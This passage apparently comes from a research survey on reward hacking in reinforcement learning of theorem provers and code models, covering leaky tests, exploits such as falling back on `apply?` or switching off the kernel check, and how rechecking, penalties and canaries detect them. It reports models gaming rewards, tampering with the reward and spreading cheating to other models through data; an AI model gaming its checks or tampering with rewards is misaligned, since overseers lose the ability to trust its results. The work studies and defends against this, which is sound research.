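In the run with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the ordinary checker's weakness caused the gaming, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of task.

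Helff and colleagues also tested existing models and found more than 90% of the shortcuts in the harder half of the tasks, as the formula for the ratio would predict. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, but Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, took 13.

### A leaky checker that did little harm

A fault that looks exploitable does not always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set as the reward. The original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang ran five pairs of 400-step runs and fixed the main analysis in advance.

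The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better. Zhang could rule out, with 95% confidence, an advantage of more than 0.75 points. Almost half of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, and most of the rest reflected problems with the tests. Wrong acceptances did not become more common as training went on. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

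This may be because no single trick worked across tasks. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Such errors resemble weakened theorem statements, whereas "Certainly" and the list of train names were more like a universal fault, because the model could reuse either one on any task. Zhang's models were small and the runs fairly short, so a larger model might still have found a reusable trick for passing the weak tests.

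### Whether learned gaming spreads to other conduct

A prover that learns to exploit its harness might also become less trustworthy elsewhere, though the evidence for this comes from outside theorem proving. Zhang cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as showing that a model that learns to game its rewards can become misaligned more broadly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites the same work, along with 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues in which models that had learned to game their rewards went on to tamper with the reward itself.

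How far this applies to provers may depend on what the exploit looks like to the model. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the leaky-test experiment lacked the "cheating semantics" behind MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. A proof that falls back on `apply?` also looks like an ordinary failed attempt, so it would probably teach a model little about cheating in general. Code that switches off the kernel check is harder to mistake for honest work, so it seems more dangerous to reward. This is a guess, since none of these experiments trained a theorem prover.

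Cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models learned to cheat without such examples, but their performance only levelled off. Removing the cheating examples prevented models from inheriting the behaviour. Developers should therefore recheck an older prover's accepted proofs before training a new prover on them.

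Repairing the reward may not undo what the prover has learned either. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a correct reward cut the rate of cheating to 3%, but the model kept the ability to cheat. Restarting from a version of the prover saved before the exploit appeared is probably safer than continuing to train the current one with a repaired harness.

### Rechecking a sample of accepted proofs

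The training record alone cannot reveal false acceptances. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this by comparing two hypothetical cases with the same verifier. Every accepted answer is correct in the first case, and some are wrong in the second. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the model, the updates and the reward curves are identical. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as a stricter check or a person who reads the proofs.

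After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager (2025) started a Lean forum discussion, *A more robust RL pipeline?*, in which Jason Rute proposed using a fast check during training and running a stricter one periodically. Rechecking can remove the incentive to exploit a fault if the harness also changes the reward when the strict check fails.

How many proofs the harness must recheck is a short calculation. Let q be the share of accepted proofs that it rechecks, c the chance that the strict check catches a false proof, and P the penalty for one that it catches. A caught proof earns −P instead of 1. The average reward of an exploit that always passes the fast check is

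(1 − qc) × 1 + qc × (−P) = 1 − qc(1 + P)

An honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and its average reward is s if the strict check never rejects a valid proof. The exploit is therefore unprofitable when

q > (1 − s) / (c(1 + P))

For a hard theorem with s = 0.05 and a strict check that catches every false proof, the harness has to recheck 95% of accepted proofs if a caught proof earns 0. With a penalty of 9, rechecking 9.5% is enough. For an easy theorem with s = 0.9, rechecking 10% is enough even without a penalty. Rechecking nearly every accepted proof of a hard theorem may be practical, because there are few such proofs at the start of training.

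Strict checkers sometimes reject valid proofs for technical reasons, and a penalty of 9 for one of these would do a lot of harm. The developer should therefore reserve large penalties for clear violations, such as using a forbidden axiom.

Group-relative training creates another problem, because it can cancel the penalty. Take the group with one exploit and seven honest failures again. If the harness catches the exploit and gives it −9, the group's standard deviation becomes nine times as large, and the exploit's advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 1 would have the same effect. If the harness catches such exploits with probability qc, their average advantage is

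2.65 × (1 − qc) − 2.65 × qc = 2.65 × (1 − 2qc)

However large the penalty, this stays positive until the harness catches more than half of them. Rechecking 10% of proofs with a penalty of 9, which looked sufficient before, would still reinforce the exploit. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the original calculation still holds. The developer can also apply the penalty after the division. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers who correct for known error rates do so after normalization for the same reason.

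Experiments suggest that partial rechecking can work, depending on how it is done. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the models still learned the trick and used it alongside correct reasoning, because the perfect checker didn't penalize it.

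*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports an experiment in which a small model had to rewrite a row of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

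In other runs, the researchers audited some or all of the accepted answers to learn which were truly correct. They used the results to adjust each update, making the wrong answers less likely while affecting overall acceptance as little as possible. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These results are encouraging, but the audits made no mistakes, and the paper warns that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction.

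### Faults that the stricter check shares

The calculation fails when the strict check has the same fault as the fast one, as with weakened statements or bugs common to every kernel. Then c is 0, and no audit rate or penalty removes the exploit's advantage. A small positive c may also be too low. With s = 0.05 and a penalty of 9, rechecking every proof works only if c is above 9.5%.

Rechecking can also lower c over time. Exploits that the strict check catches stop earning reward, so a growing share of the remaining exploits are ones it misses. A developer who measures c on the first false proofs found will probably overestimate how well the check works later.

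A check that works differently is less likely to share the fault. GasStationManager asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read one of DeepSeek's false proofs without access to Lean. Both identified the `apply?` line as a gap, but they also rejected a valid DeepSeek proof because they couldn't follow its tactics. Newer models are probably better at this, but a model's verdict is still more suitable for choosing which proofs a person should inspect than for setting a penalty.

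GasStationManager also suggested mixing canaries, which are statements known to be false, into the training problems. If the harness accepts a proof of one, something is wrong even if every checker agrees, so canaries can expose a kernel bug that the fast and strict checks share. They can't expose a weakened statement elsewhere in the training set, because its proof is valid.

Rute doubted that canaries would catch everything, because a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. DeepSeek's prover may have treated the theorem it was proving as true and `apply?` as a legitimate step in the proof. Less obvious falsehoods would make better canaries. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select for models that exploit the checker only on statements that look true.
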